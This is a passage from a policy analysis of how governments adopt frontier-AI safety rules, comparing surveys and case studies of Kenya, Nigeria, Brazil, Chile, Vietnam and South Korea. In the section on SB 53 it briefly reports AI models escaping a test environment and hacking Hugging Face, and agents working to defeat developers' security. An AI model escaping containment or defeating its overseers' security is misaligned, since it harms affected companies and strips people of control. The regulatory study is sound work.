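Donor and network ties also overlap. Kenya belongs to the international evaluation network with Britain, Japan and the EU, and it receives aid from all three. This overlap would make it hard to separate the effects of donors and networks, even in a statistical model with a term for each.

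Some measures are ambiguous. Many researchers use the share of countries that already have a policy to measure international norms, but Gilardi points out that one study of pension reform used it to measure learning. Meseguer and Gilardi add that most models assume a mechanism affects every government equally, although one government may study a policy carefully while another copies it.

A more basic obstacle is that very few frontier rules exist. Estimating four separate ties requires data on dozens of adoptions, and only a handful of jurisdictions have put duties on frontier developers into binding law.

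### What earlier studies found

In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book on the spread of markets and democracy, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and mimicry as explanations, but little for coercion or learning. They think governments usually can't gather enough information, or draw good enough inferences from it, to learn rationally.

Privatisation is the main example. It has proved very hard to show that privatisation makes companies more profitable or economies more productive, though economists long treated Margaret Thatcher's sales of British state companies as a successful experiment from which other governments had learned. One study found that countries with more American-trained economists were more likely to privatise. Another found that governments followed the US corporate tax reform of 1986 despite evidence that it did not work.

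The book's chapters give more support for learning than its conclusion does. Two of the seven ruled learning out, and the one on women's rights did not explicitly test for it. The other four found at least some learning. For example, governments were more likely to sign investment treaties when the treaties seemed to bring in investment, and more likely to open up to foreign capital when neighbours that had done so were growing.

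Other researchers have found more evidence of learning. Covadonga Meseguer calculated what governments should have believed about the effect of market reforms on growth, given their own experience, their region's and the world's. These beliefs helped predict which governments adopted the reforms, though better for some policies than for others. Gilardi and two colleagues found that rich countries were more likely to adopt health-care reforms that seemed to have cut spending elsewhere, and that results mattered more over time. The growing importance of results fits poorly with the theory that Sharman applied to money laundering, in which mimicry becomes the main reason for adopting a rule once enough states have it.

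Much of the disagreement is about how carefully a government has to reason before it counts as learning. Researchers disagree less about where learning happens, which is mostly where results appear quickly and are easy to measure. An investment treaty is supposed to attract investment, and a finance ministry can look up whether investment rose. Garrett and colleagues doubt that learning theory applies to women's rights treaties, because nobody has a clear prediction of what measurable benefits they should bring. A rule against rare AI disasters has a clear enough purpose, but for many years a government can't tell whether the rule is working or it has just been lucky.

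### Evidence from a single law

There are so few frontier laws to compare that most of the evidence has to come from how officials wrote each one. Copied text is the most obvious clue. In a case that Gilardi takes from Sharman, Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens, and the Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on Mexico's list.

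Copying this careless is strong evidence that nobody thought about what the rule would do, but ordinary similarity is much weaker evidence. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. For each pair of registers, it divides the number of information fields that both have by the number that at least one has. The average was 0.53. Chile's and Colombia's registers were the most similar, at 0.85.

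Registers that started within two years of each other were hardly more alike (0.54) than the rest (0.50), a difference that could easily be chance, so their timing is weak evidence that neighbours copied each other. Any register needs the name of the system and the office responsible for it, so two governments can design much the same form separately. Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone can't establish borrowing. They would want evidence of a connection, such as a shared template, technical advice from abroad or an account of how officials made their decisions.

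Even proof that a state borrowed a rule does not establish its motive. A ministry that has seen good results abroad may copy the wording to save six months of drafting, and a sensible lawyer would probably advise it to do so.

Changes to fit local needs, like those the Philippine central bank made to the Basel rules, show that somebody thought about what the rule would do at home, but not that anyone studied what it had done abroad. A record of whom the drafters consulted can help show whether they did. They could have learned about results from a regulator who had enforced the rule, but if they spoke only to advisers who favored the rule, they probably just heard arguments for adopting it.

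A budget and staff for a rule are also evidence that a government believes in it, since belief is a reason to pay for them. A missing budget is weaker evidence of disbelief, because the government may just be poor.

Eight questions follow for anyone trying to explain a frontier-risk provision:

1. Had the original rule produced any results when the drafters wrote theirs?
2. Did the drafters cite those results, and would the results have looked different if the rule had failed?
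3. Did they also examine failures, and governments that had considered the rule and rejected it?
4. When bad news about the original rule arrived, did they change their own text?
5. Does their text contain institutions, thresholds or references that make sense only in the country it came from?
6. Where they departed from the original, can they give a reason based on local conditions?
7. Did they consult anyone with first-hand experience of running the rule?
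8. Did the government provide money and staff?

A government can't have learned from results that didn't exist, whatever the other answers are. No single answer proves that it learned, but mimicry would be a poor explanation if it cited results, revised its text after bad news and hired people to run the rule.

### What there was to learn from by December 2026

A government can learn about the danger of frontier models without learning anything about rules for them. In the invented example, evidence about the danger changes the benefit of a working rule, while evidence about the rule changes its probability of success. Suppose that after an alarming incident the government values a working rule at 15 instead of 10. The expected benefit rises from 3 to 4.5 (0.3 × 15), so the government now adopts the rule, although it is no more confident that the rule works. The incident gives officials a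 reason to act, but they haven't learned from it which country's law to copy.

California intended SB 53 partly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks.

The law's first real test came in late July, when two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of this triggered a duty under SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's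 view that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The statute counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injures nobody can fall outside that definition.

This is the clearest result SB 53 has produced, and it is a reason not to copy the reporting duty unchanged. If the likelihood ratio were 0.5, the hypothetical government's confidence would drop from 0.3 to 0.18. But the defect looks fixable. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The company wanted a narrow definition of a serious incident, centred on models that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, said the governor should have signed his original bill, SB 1047.

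Governor Newsom partly agreed. In September he signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he then ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and AI agents working to defeat their developers' security.

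When Newsom changed his mind, he had learned mostly about the risk and not the remedy, because nobody had yet seen a mandatory kill switch work. His change of mind fits bounded learning fairly well, because the incidents were dramatic and happened at companies based in his own state. It would also fit careful Bayesian updating, since models had now done something that was largely hypothetical when he vetoed SB 1047.

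In November, the California governor's office announced further steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. A government that copied SB 53 in 2026 therefore has a law that California already considers too weak.

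New York and Illinois may have copied the gap in California's SB 53, since both settled their texts before it became news. They probably did if their definitions of an incident closely follow California's.

Official figures will come soon but may not help other governments much. California's Office of Emergency Services owes the legislature its first yearly report on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Johnson (2025) of CalMatters notes that the report will be anonymous, so the public won't know which models were involved. The law also exempts the individual incident reports from public records requests, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database.

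If the first report lists no incidents, the models may have been safe, or the definition may have been too narrow to catch what went wrong. After July, the second explanation would be hard to dismiss. If the report lists five, a reader abroad won't know whether the reporting duty exposed real dangers or developers reported trivial faults to be on the safe side. Californian officials can read the underlying reports and may learn much more.

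Much of the published case for SB 53 still rests on arguments about its design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That may well be right, but the argument doesn't depend on how the law has worked since it took effect.

The EU has had even less time to produce results, since the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August. Developers' answers to the Commission's November questions about safety incidents would mainly be evidence about risk. To learn about the rule's effect, a foreign government would have to know whether a developer changed a model because of it, and companies usually give regulators that information in confidence. The EU's experience is more useful on cost, since a ministry planning its own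 AI office can learn something from the size of the Commission's evaluation unit.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for the most powerful models start at 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, so for most of 2026 foreign officials could study its guidance to companies but not how companies respond to penalties.

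Bills drafted since August 2026 make it easier to tell learning from mimicry than earlier ones do, because the drafters could have known that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack. They were probably paying attention to results if they extended California's definition of an incident to models still in testing, and probably not if they kept it unchanged.

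## What these states have adopted so far

In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues published the first provision-by-provision survey of rules on general-purpose AI. It covers all such rules that twenty jurisdictions had adopted or formally proposed by 30 July. They chose the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read. The twenty include the EU as well as France and Germany.

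### How they counted

A law, guideline, strategy or bill qualified for the dataset if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, as what it governed, or if it contained provisions that respond to risks specific to these models. Two such risks qualified even in a text about AI in general: loss of control, meaning systems that people can't reliably correct or shut down, and serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

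The researchers then searched each text for risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and usually recorded one provision per section. The AI model Claude Opus proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The dataset has 101 instruments and 382 provisions, plus 205 entries for searches that found nothing. It leaves out court judgments, companies' voluntary commitments, and anything on defence or national security, where many rules are secret.

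These counts partly reflect drafting style, since a statute with many short sections produces more provisions than a compact one with the same duties. They also include bills, so some of the 382 provisions have no legal effect. The categories come largely from EU, OECD and G7 texts, which Schwab and colleagues admit is one reason the EU appears to have the most complete rules. They also warn against generalising from the twenty to other countries.

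### How much of it is binding

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. The United Kingdom has 12 and South Korea has 8.

Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Two of them, France and Germany, are directly subject to EU law. A third is apparently the United Arab Emirates, which has two binding provisions in a Dubai financial zone. The other seven have no binding rules from any source: Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland.

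Binding status is also an imperfect guide to what companies do. Japan has 25 provisions and none is binding, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The United Kingdom has 12 binding provisions, but the two statutes that contain them, one on online safety and one on crime, place no duty on providers of general-purpose models.

Among the developing states, Brazil looks like a leader until one checks what its binding rules are about:

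| State | Strongest rules in force or proposed | What they govern |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Binding law (18 provisions) | The courts' own use of AI, synthetic material in election campaigns, and crime |
| India | Binding law (1 provision) | Online platforms |
| Peru | Binding law | Crime |
| Kenya | A national strategy and a code of practice, with a bill pending | AI in general |
| Chile | A bill | AI in general |
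| Nigeria | A bill | The digital economy, including AI |
| South Africa | Nothing | The government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026 |

No binding rule in this table requires a frontier developer to do anything before it releases a model. For example, Brazil's courts must have the impact assessments of their AI systems audited, but the company that trained the underlying model has no such duty. The provisions that would bind developers are in bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, none of which had passed when the survey closed.

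This pattern makes sense because courts, electoral authorities and financial supervisors wrote most of the rules, and they wrote them for the people they already had power over. About four in five of the 144 public bodies named in the texts existed before they had anything to do with AI.

Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of the rules passed by states without a frontier developer apply to government purchasing, public services, online platforms and financial firms. This complicates their dispute with Anton Leicht, who wants these states to concentrate on how people use AI, because the states have mostly done so already.

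The EU's influence is uneven in the same way. The AI Act classifies high-risk systems mainly by their use, and has a separate classification for general-purpose models. Other governments in the sample have adopted the first classification, but none has adopted the second except South Korea, which has its own version. So a country said to have copied the AI Act may well have left out the part about frontier models.

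### Which dangers the rules name

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on risk assessment. The researchers recorded which risks each provision names, and a provision could name several. The most common category was risks that cut across many areas, named in 29 provisions. Fundamental rights and cybersecurity were each named in 21, and threats to democracy or manipulation of the public in 15. Loss of control and CBRN weapons were each named in 11.

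At least five of the eleven provisions on each of these two risks come from the EU. Outside the EU, only Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework, both names CBRN weapons and covers the period before a model's release. Taiwan has asked its sectoral authorities, not developers, to classify AI risks in fifteen areas, including CBRN weapons. South Korea's act binds developers but names neither risk, referring instead to matters such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability.

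A government can require developers to deal with a danger without naming it. For example, a regulator could read a duty to assess "serious risks" as covering biological weapons. But developers would have little idea what to test for, and a small regulator would have to defend its reading against their lawyers.

### What governments have banned

Of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities (roughly five).

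Most of the bans concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights, where governments already had laws they could extend. A country with a law against sexual images of children, for example, needs only an amendment to cover images made with AI. Legislators have no earlier law to work from when they want to ban a model that can copy itself to another computer.

Of the 127 prohibitions, only one concerns CBRN weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. More concern loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly in ethics documents that use the word "should". The wording varies widely. The Emirati texts oppose AI that hurts or deceives people autonomously. An assessment framework for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, refers to kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for human approval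 before an AI system takes a critical action. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice agree not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable. None of the prohibitions sets a measurable level of capability at which it takes effect.

The near absence of CBRN bans does not make it legal to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. All seven developing states in the sample belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which obliges them to outlaw such weapons however they are made. Some may also have relevant rules in national security law, which the researchers excluded. But these states do not require developers to find out whether a model gives this kind of help and to stop it from doing so.

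Many bans also have no obvious means of enforcement. Fifty-six percent do not specify who would notice a breach. The strictest bans are the worst, with 27 of the 39 absolute bans including no way to detect one. The police can enforce bans in a criminal code, and they are used to investigating fake images, but they are much less likely to notice that a model has acquired a dangerous ability.

### Whether anyone outside the EU must test a model

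Evaluation is a common subject, with 136 provisions in sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are binding. Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about one of the six, Article 30 of South Korea's act. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU "imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer", but later list both this article and Article 55 of the EU AI Act as binding provisions that require evaluation by the company that built the model.

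The wording of Article 30 supports the abstract. A company that provides "high-impact" AI must make an effort to have it verified or certified beforehand. A regulator would probably struggle to penalise a company that had made some effort but still had no certificate. Whether AI counts as "high-impact" also depends on the field in which people use it, such as health care or hiring, not on how capable the model is. The researchers presumably coded Article 30 as binding because it is part of a binding statute, but it does not oblige a frontier developer to test anything.

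South Korea does require companies responsible for the most powerful models to identify, assess and reduce the models' risks, which Schwab and colleagues count as risk assessment. The statute doesn't specify any tests, though a company could hardly do this well without testing the model. Within the sample, then, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and only the EU and South Korea have general laws requiring them to assess the models' risks.

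### A broader index of responsible AI

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, appears to show faster progress. It assessed 135 countries on seventeen policy topics, including children's rights, gender equality, environmental impact and public procurement. National experts collected the evidence, which covers November 2023 to September 2025.

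Since the first edition, the average number of topics that developing countries' frameworks cover has risen by 83 percent, from 2.5 to 4.7. In developed countries it rose by 35 percent, from 8.2 to 11.1. The percentage increase was larger in developing countries because they started so low. They added about 2.1 topics on average and developed countries added 2.9, so the gap between them grew.

Most of the new coverage in developing countries is soft law. Where a framework covered a topic, it was non-binding in 78 percent of cases in the Global South (the index's term for developing economies), compared with 42 percent in the Global North. Only nine of the 76 gains in enforceability recorded in the index were in the South.

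Most of this difference comes from the EU. The AI Act, together with other EU rules, accounts for 51 of the 76 gains because it applied in all 21 EU countries that the index covers. Without those 51, the South has nine of 25 gains, still a minority, but a much larger one. Nine is a little puzzling, because a Peruvian decree of September 2025 alone has binding rules on thirteen of the index's topics. Perhaps an earlier Peruvian law already covered some of them, or perhaps the researchers counted only topics on which soft law had become binding.

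Peru shows how different the two surveys are. Adams and colleagues praise the decree as one of the strongest binding AI laws in the Global South. It bans deceptive manipulation, requires human review and makes organisations assess the effect on human rights before they use AI in areas such as employment or education. Schwab and colleagues credit Peru only with a criminal statute, presumably because the decree regulates AI by its use and has no rules specific to general-purpose models. Both surveys can be right, since the decree may do a lot for a job applicant rejected by an algorithm but does not require OpenAI to check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

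The index can't show whether frontier-risk provisions are spreading, since none of its seventeen topics is specifically about the most capable models. Its closest topic is safety and security, which about thirty more countries now cover. According to Adams and colleagues, much of this activity concerns technical safeguards such as reliability, resilience and protection against misuse. A country could therefore improve its score considerably without adopting any frontier-risk provisions. The index's Global South also includes China, which has its own frontier developers, and Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which have far more money than Kenya to spend on regulation.

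The index is more informative about what happens after adoption. The researchers found evidence that governments were carrying out their frameworks in 45 percent of cases in the Global South, compared with 55 percent worldwide. That evidence was often weak, since 70 countries had held training courses or workshops but only 28 had an independent oversight body. Some governments may be doing work that they don't publicise, but these figures suggest that many frameworks have little practical effect.

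### Laws that both surveys missed

Schwab and colleagues left out most developing countries, several of which now have AI laws. Adams and colleagues cover some of the earlier laws. The Kyrgyz Republic's Digital Code of 2025 lets people object to automated decisions and requires risk assessments for AI systems that cover environmental effects. Ethiopia's data protection law of 2024 gives people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a decision about them. El Salvador's AI law of 2025 aims mainly to promote the industry and attract developers.

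In January 2026, too late for the index, Uzbekistan amended its law on information technology to set general principles for AI and clarify the regulator's powers, according to Gov.uz's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The amendments also limit the use of AI in decisions that affect people's rights, as Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan tightens oversight of AI with penalties for data misuse* (2026) reports. Anyone who uses AI to process personal data unlawfully faces a fine of roughly $1,690 to $3,380, according to Legal 500's *Amendments and Additions Introduced to the Law "On Personal Data"*. These provisions have little to do with severe risks from frontier models.

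Some governments have not passed AI laws. In a survey running to July 2025, Okolo and Raji list Rwanda and Indonesia among the countries with national AI strategies but mention no AI bill in either.

#### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's law of November 2025, *On Artificial Intelligence*, is more ambitious. According to the unofficial translation on the state's legal database, the owner of an AI system must identify its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis at least once a year. This resembles a frontier-risk provision, but the law's definitions fit frontier models badly. It defines an AI model as a software product for "specialized tasks", which is nearly the opposite of general-purpose.

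The law also sorts systems by what would happen if they were disrupted or stopped working. A high-risk system is one whose failure could cause an emergency or do serious damage to the economy or national security. This test suits the software that runs a power station, but not a chatbot that could help with a biological weapon, since that harm would come from the chatbot working rather than failing. If nobody would suffer much from losing the chatbot for a day, its owner could reasonably put it in the lowest category.

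One clause of the law comes close to addressing loss of control. It creates a separate class for systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, but leaves the rules for them to other legislation. The law words its bans as prohibitions on systems with certain "functional capabilities", but most of them cover things like manipulation, social scoring and reading people's emotions without consent, which closely resemble the uses that the EU bans.

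#### Vietnam

Vietnam came closest to adopting the EU's rules for frontier models. In late August 2025, the government assigned its science ministry to write an AI law, and the ministry published a draft about a month later. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations* describes a section on general-purpose models that drew heavily on EU concepts. Every provider would have had to keep technical documentation and reduce risks. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have had to test them adversarially, protect them against cyberattacks and report incidents.

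By late November the ministry had cut back the obligations for general-purpose models. It had also dropped requirements for foreign providers to register and to store data locally (Dinh, *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*, 2025). The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December. The chapter on managing risk has no special duties for general-purpose models in the government's translation (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Later chapters describe these models as something the state should fund and build.

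VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the state news agency, names the EU and South Korea as models for the safeguards on high-risk systems, and compares the measures to promote AI with Japan's. Vietnam can't have learned from the results of those safeguards, because South Korea's act took effect six weeks after the vote in Hanoi and the EU's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. The drafters also departed from the EU model by removing the part on general-purpose models, which they had included earlier. The other changes in November suggest that they wanted to make the law easier for foreign companies, which would fit competition for investment, though the drafts alone can't prove that.

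Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Most systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, but those in health, education and finance have until September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026).

Vietnam still adopted one general duty that could matter for frontier risk. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The law applies to foreign companies that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model. A serious incident can be an event that only "poses a risk of causing" significant harm, including harm to cybersecurity. The definition is broader than California's, which did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. A similar break-in by a system operating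 in Vietnam would probably count, though lawyers could argue about whether a model in internal testing is in operation.

In the sample that Schwab and colleagues studied, no provider outside the EU had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Vietnam has now imposed one, which applies equally to frontier models and credit-scoring programs.

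## Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, Chile and South Korea: learning or mimicry?

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted general AI laws with mandatory duties for providers, and South Korea has one in force. The four bills were still in committee at the end of July 2026. Only Brazil's would combine duties to assess systemic risks, evaluate systems and report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues overstate what is in the other bills when they describe the four as the only texts outside the EU that would impose all three duties. Their own dataset contains no incident reporting duty for Chile or Nigeria, and its only entry on incident reporting for Kenya is a promise in the national AI strategy to set up a reporting channel.

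### Kenya

Senator Karen Nyamu's bill came out on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). It would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, who would classify AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. The high-risk class is for systems in critical sectors such as health care, finance and public administration. Anyone who provides or deploys a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before putting it to use.

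The clause most relevant to frontier risk bans "unacceptable" systems, those that pose severe threats. Deploying or operating one would be a crime, with a fine of up to 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000), two years in prison, or both. In principle, a Commissioner could apply the ban to a model that helps people make biological weapons. But the bill has no compute threshold and leaves the detailed criteria for each class to later regulations, so someone would still have to decide what abilities make a model a severe threat.

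The four classes come from the EU AI Act. TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes the bill as borrowing heavily from the Act, and the two share much of their vocabulary, including "post-market surveillance" and "regulatory sandboxes" (supervised trials of new products). But Nyamu's bill has no equivalent of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the EU's frontier-risk provisions. The bill also lets the Commissioner choose which practices to ban, whereas the Act lists them.

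Other parts of the bill originated in Kenya. Providers whose AI affects employment would have to assess how many jobs it might displace and help retrain workers. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026), a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, these duties suit a labour market in which AI already threatens routine work. The bill also treats agriculture as a high-risk sector, unlike the EU, and requires consent before anyone uses a person's face or voice.

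These additions match concerns in Kenya. The digest mentions job losses, the originality of academic and creative work, and children's use of AI. On 6 February the High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI. iAfrica also reported fears of deepfakes before future elections. None of these concerns is about catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

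This is Kenya's second attempt at an AI law. A 2023 bill from the Robotics Society of Kenya would have introduced licences for AI and robotics. Okolo and Raji report that critics found it too narrow and lacking in effective enforcement. The new bill provides for a regulator that can carry out inspections, so Nyamu may well have learned from those critics.

She can't have learned from the EU's results with the main duty she copied, because deployers there don't have to follow it until December 2027. In November 2025, three months before the Kenyan bill came out, the European Commission proposed delaying its high-risk rules. That gave anyone following events in Brussels a reason to wait, or at least to explain why Kenya should go first. Gichana (2026) makes a similar point in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, noting that governments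 worldwide increasingly prefer flexible principles.

One of the bill's official purposes is to align Kenya with international AI standards, which is consistent with mimicry but also with a practical wish to spare companies from conflicting rules. According to EY (2026), the bill's memorandum also presents it as a response to gaps in existing laws. The University of Nairobi analysis disputes part of this, because the bill adds new rules without explaining how they fit with the Data Protection Act and other laws that already overlap with them.

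The bill doesn't specify how much funding the Commissioner's office would get. The money would come from the National Assembly, grants, donations and the office's own earnings. The office would have to use it to assess risks, audit AI systems, keep a public register, investigate complaints and run AI literacy programmes across the country. This looks very much like the premature load bearing that Pritchett and colleagues warn about.

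Kenya's Senate sought public comments on the Artificial Intelligence Bill only after its first reading. Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, reported on the consultation on 21 April, and the committee's report was due on 2 May. Mzalendo's parliamentary tracker page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, listed the bill as still awaiting its second reading in late August. According to Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, it must then also go through the National Assembly because it concerns county governments.

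### Nigeria

AI takes up only 15 of the 84 sections in the National Assembly of Nigeria's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025). Most of the others concern electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services. The regulator would be an existing agency, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA).

The bill's strongest power over frontier risk is in section 67, which would let NITDA suspend activities involving AI systems that pose "imminent or serious risks". NITDA could act before harm occurs. The bill also covers companies abroad if people in Nigeria use their systems. But the chapter doesn't define a serious risk, and it has no compute threshold or separate tier for general-purpose models. It mentions large language models only as an example of AI.

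Developers and deployers would have to manage risks, assess impacts, keep records and make their systems reliable. The extent of these obligations would depend on the level of risk and on their "technical and economic capacity". This is a sensible adaptation for a country with many small companies. It is also a crude substitute for a compute threshold, since OpenAI would have to do far more than a start-up in Lagos.

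Some of the chapter's wording comes from the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, which Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced in the UK Parliament in November 2023. NITDA would monitor AI risks, consult industry about new trends, accredit independent auditors, and support trials that help innovators "get new technologies to market". The British bill lists the same four functions in almost the same words. The Nigerian text replaces "across the economy" with "across the Federal Republic of Nigeria" when describing the risks to be monitored.

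Holmes's bill never became law. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* records that it reached third reading in the House of Lords in May 2024. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, but Westminster Brief lists nothing after the first reading. No regulator has carried out these functions under the bill, so Nigeria can't have learned from its results.

Mimicry isn't a very good explanation either, because copying a failed bill from one member of the Lords brings a government little prestige. The drafters probably needed a list of functions for a regulator and found a usable one, written in English for a similar legal system. Such convenience may explain a good deal of copied law, though it isn't among the four mechanisms that Simmons and colleagues describe.

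Nigeria's drafters seem to have used several other sources. The bill calls the parties it regulates "artificial intelligence agents", as Brazil's bill does, and makes them liable for "moral damages", a phrase that is standard in Brazilian law but less common in Nigeria's English-derived system. The penalties closely follow Nigeria's own Data Protection Act of 2023. NITDA could order a company to fix a violation, compensate victims, account for its profits, or pay up to 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2 percent of its Nigerian revenue, whichever is higher.

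The case for the bill was mainly economic. The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, presented it as a way to attract private investment and help the digital economy reach 21 percent of GDP by 2027, according to NALTF, the National Assembly's library trust fund. The bill requires the government to budget for grants to local technology companies, but its AI chapter sets aside no money for supervising AI.

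A public hearing took place in Abuja in November 2025, after what TechAfrica News (2025) called a broad and inclusive review. The supporters named in AllAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance* were all public bodies, including the postal service and the state satellite company. Accountability Lab Nigeria told legislators that the bill's AI sections lacked any requirement to assess effects on human rights. The bill does require impact assessments, but it doesn't specify what kind or require anyone to publish them.

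Nigeria's legislators had other AI bills to choose from. Okolo and Raji describe four that the House of Representatives merged and passed at second reading in December 2024, and IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* mentions a further bill for a national AI commission. In *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (January 2026), WeeTracker expected the digital economy bill to become law by March, but it had not done so by the end of July.

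### Brazil

Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, has gone further than the other three. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

Brazil's bill also comes closest to the EU's rules for frontier models. Under the Senate's text, the developer of a general-purpose or generative system with "systemic risk" would have to test it for foreseeable risks before release and document any that remained. The senators took the term "systemic risk" from the EU but gave it a meaning closer to data protection law. They defined it by a system's effects on fundamental rights, while the EU relies on a model's capabilities and the computation used to train it. A developer might therefore comply by studying discrimination and privacy without testing whether its system could help with biological weapons.

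Article 42 would require developers to report serious incidents but leaves the authorities in each sector to set the deadline. Schwab and colleagues point out that the duty is hard to breach if it has no deadline.

Brazil appears to have prepared more carefully than Kenya or Nigeria. In 2022 a Senate commission of eighteen jurists held public hearings and compared foreign rules before writing the first version of the bill. The senators later added payment for authors and artists whose work developers use to train models, which the EU Act does not require. The EU Act was still only a proposal when the jurists studied it, so they could learn what the EU intended and what critics thought of it, but not whether it worked.

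The senators had better evidence at home, where Brazil's data protection authority had made Meta change how it collected Brazilians' posts for AI training before they voted. The bill would have the same authority coordinate AI regulation. That choice could reflect learning from results, though the authority was also the obvious candidate.

### Chile

President Gabriel Boric's government introduced Chile's AI bill in May 2024. The bill bans certain AI systems outright and has four provisions that make evaluations mandatory for providers and deployers. Few laws or bills outside the EU go that far. But the duties depend mainly on what a system is for, as in the EU's high-risk rules, and the bill has no compute threshold.

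Schwab and colleagues interviewed two Chilean experts. One said the government's substitute text was closely modelled on the EU AI Act and recalled that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at the public hearings. Both noted that the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the text, and they expected it to go no further in its present form.

Of the five cases, Chile's fits mimicry best. Its bill stayed close to the EU's AI Act, a prestigious foreign law that had no results yet, and the people it would affect objected. Chile might still have kept close to the Act's wording after studying it carefully, and UNESCO had spent a year advising the country on its AI policy. But that advice could not have included evidence of how the EU's rules worked.

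Meanwhile, Chile's national consumer agency has had some effect with a softer rule, a recommendation that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to one of the experts. Chilean legislators can learn from this local result, though it is modest because labelling a chatbot costs a company far less than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

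### South Korea

South Korean companies such as Naver, LG and SK Telecom train their own large models. The National Assembly merged nineteen bills into the Framework Act and passed it in December 2024. It left the technical details to a government decree, which took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026. The Act's strongest clause on frontier risk is the duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models.

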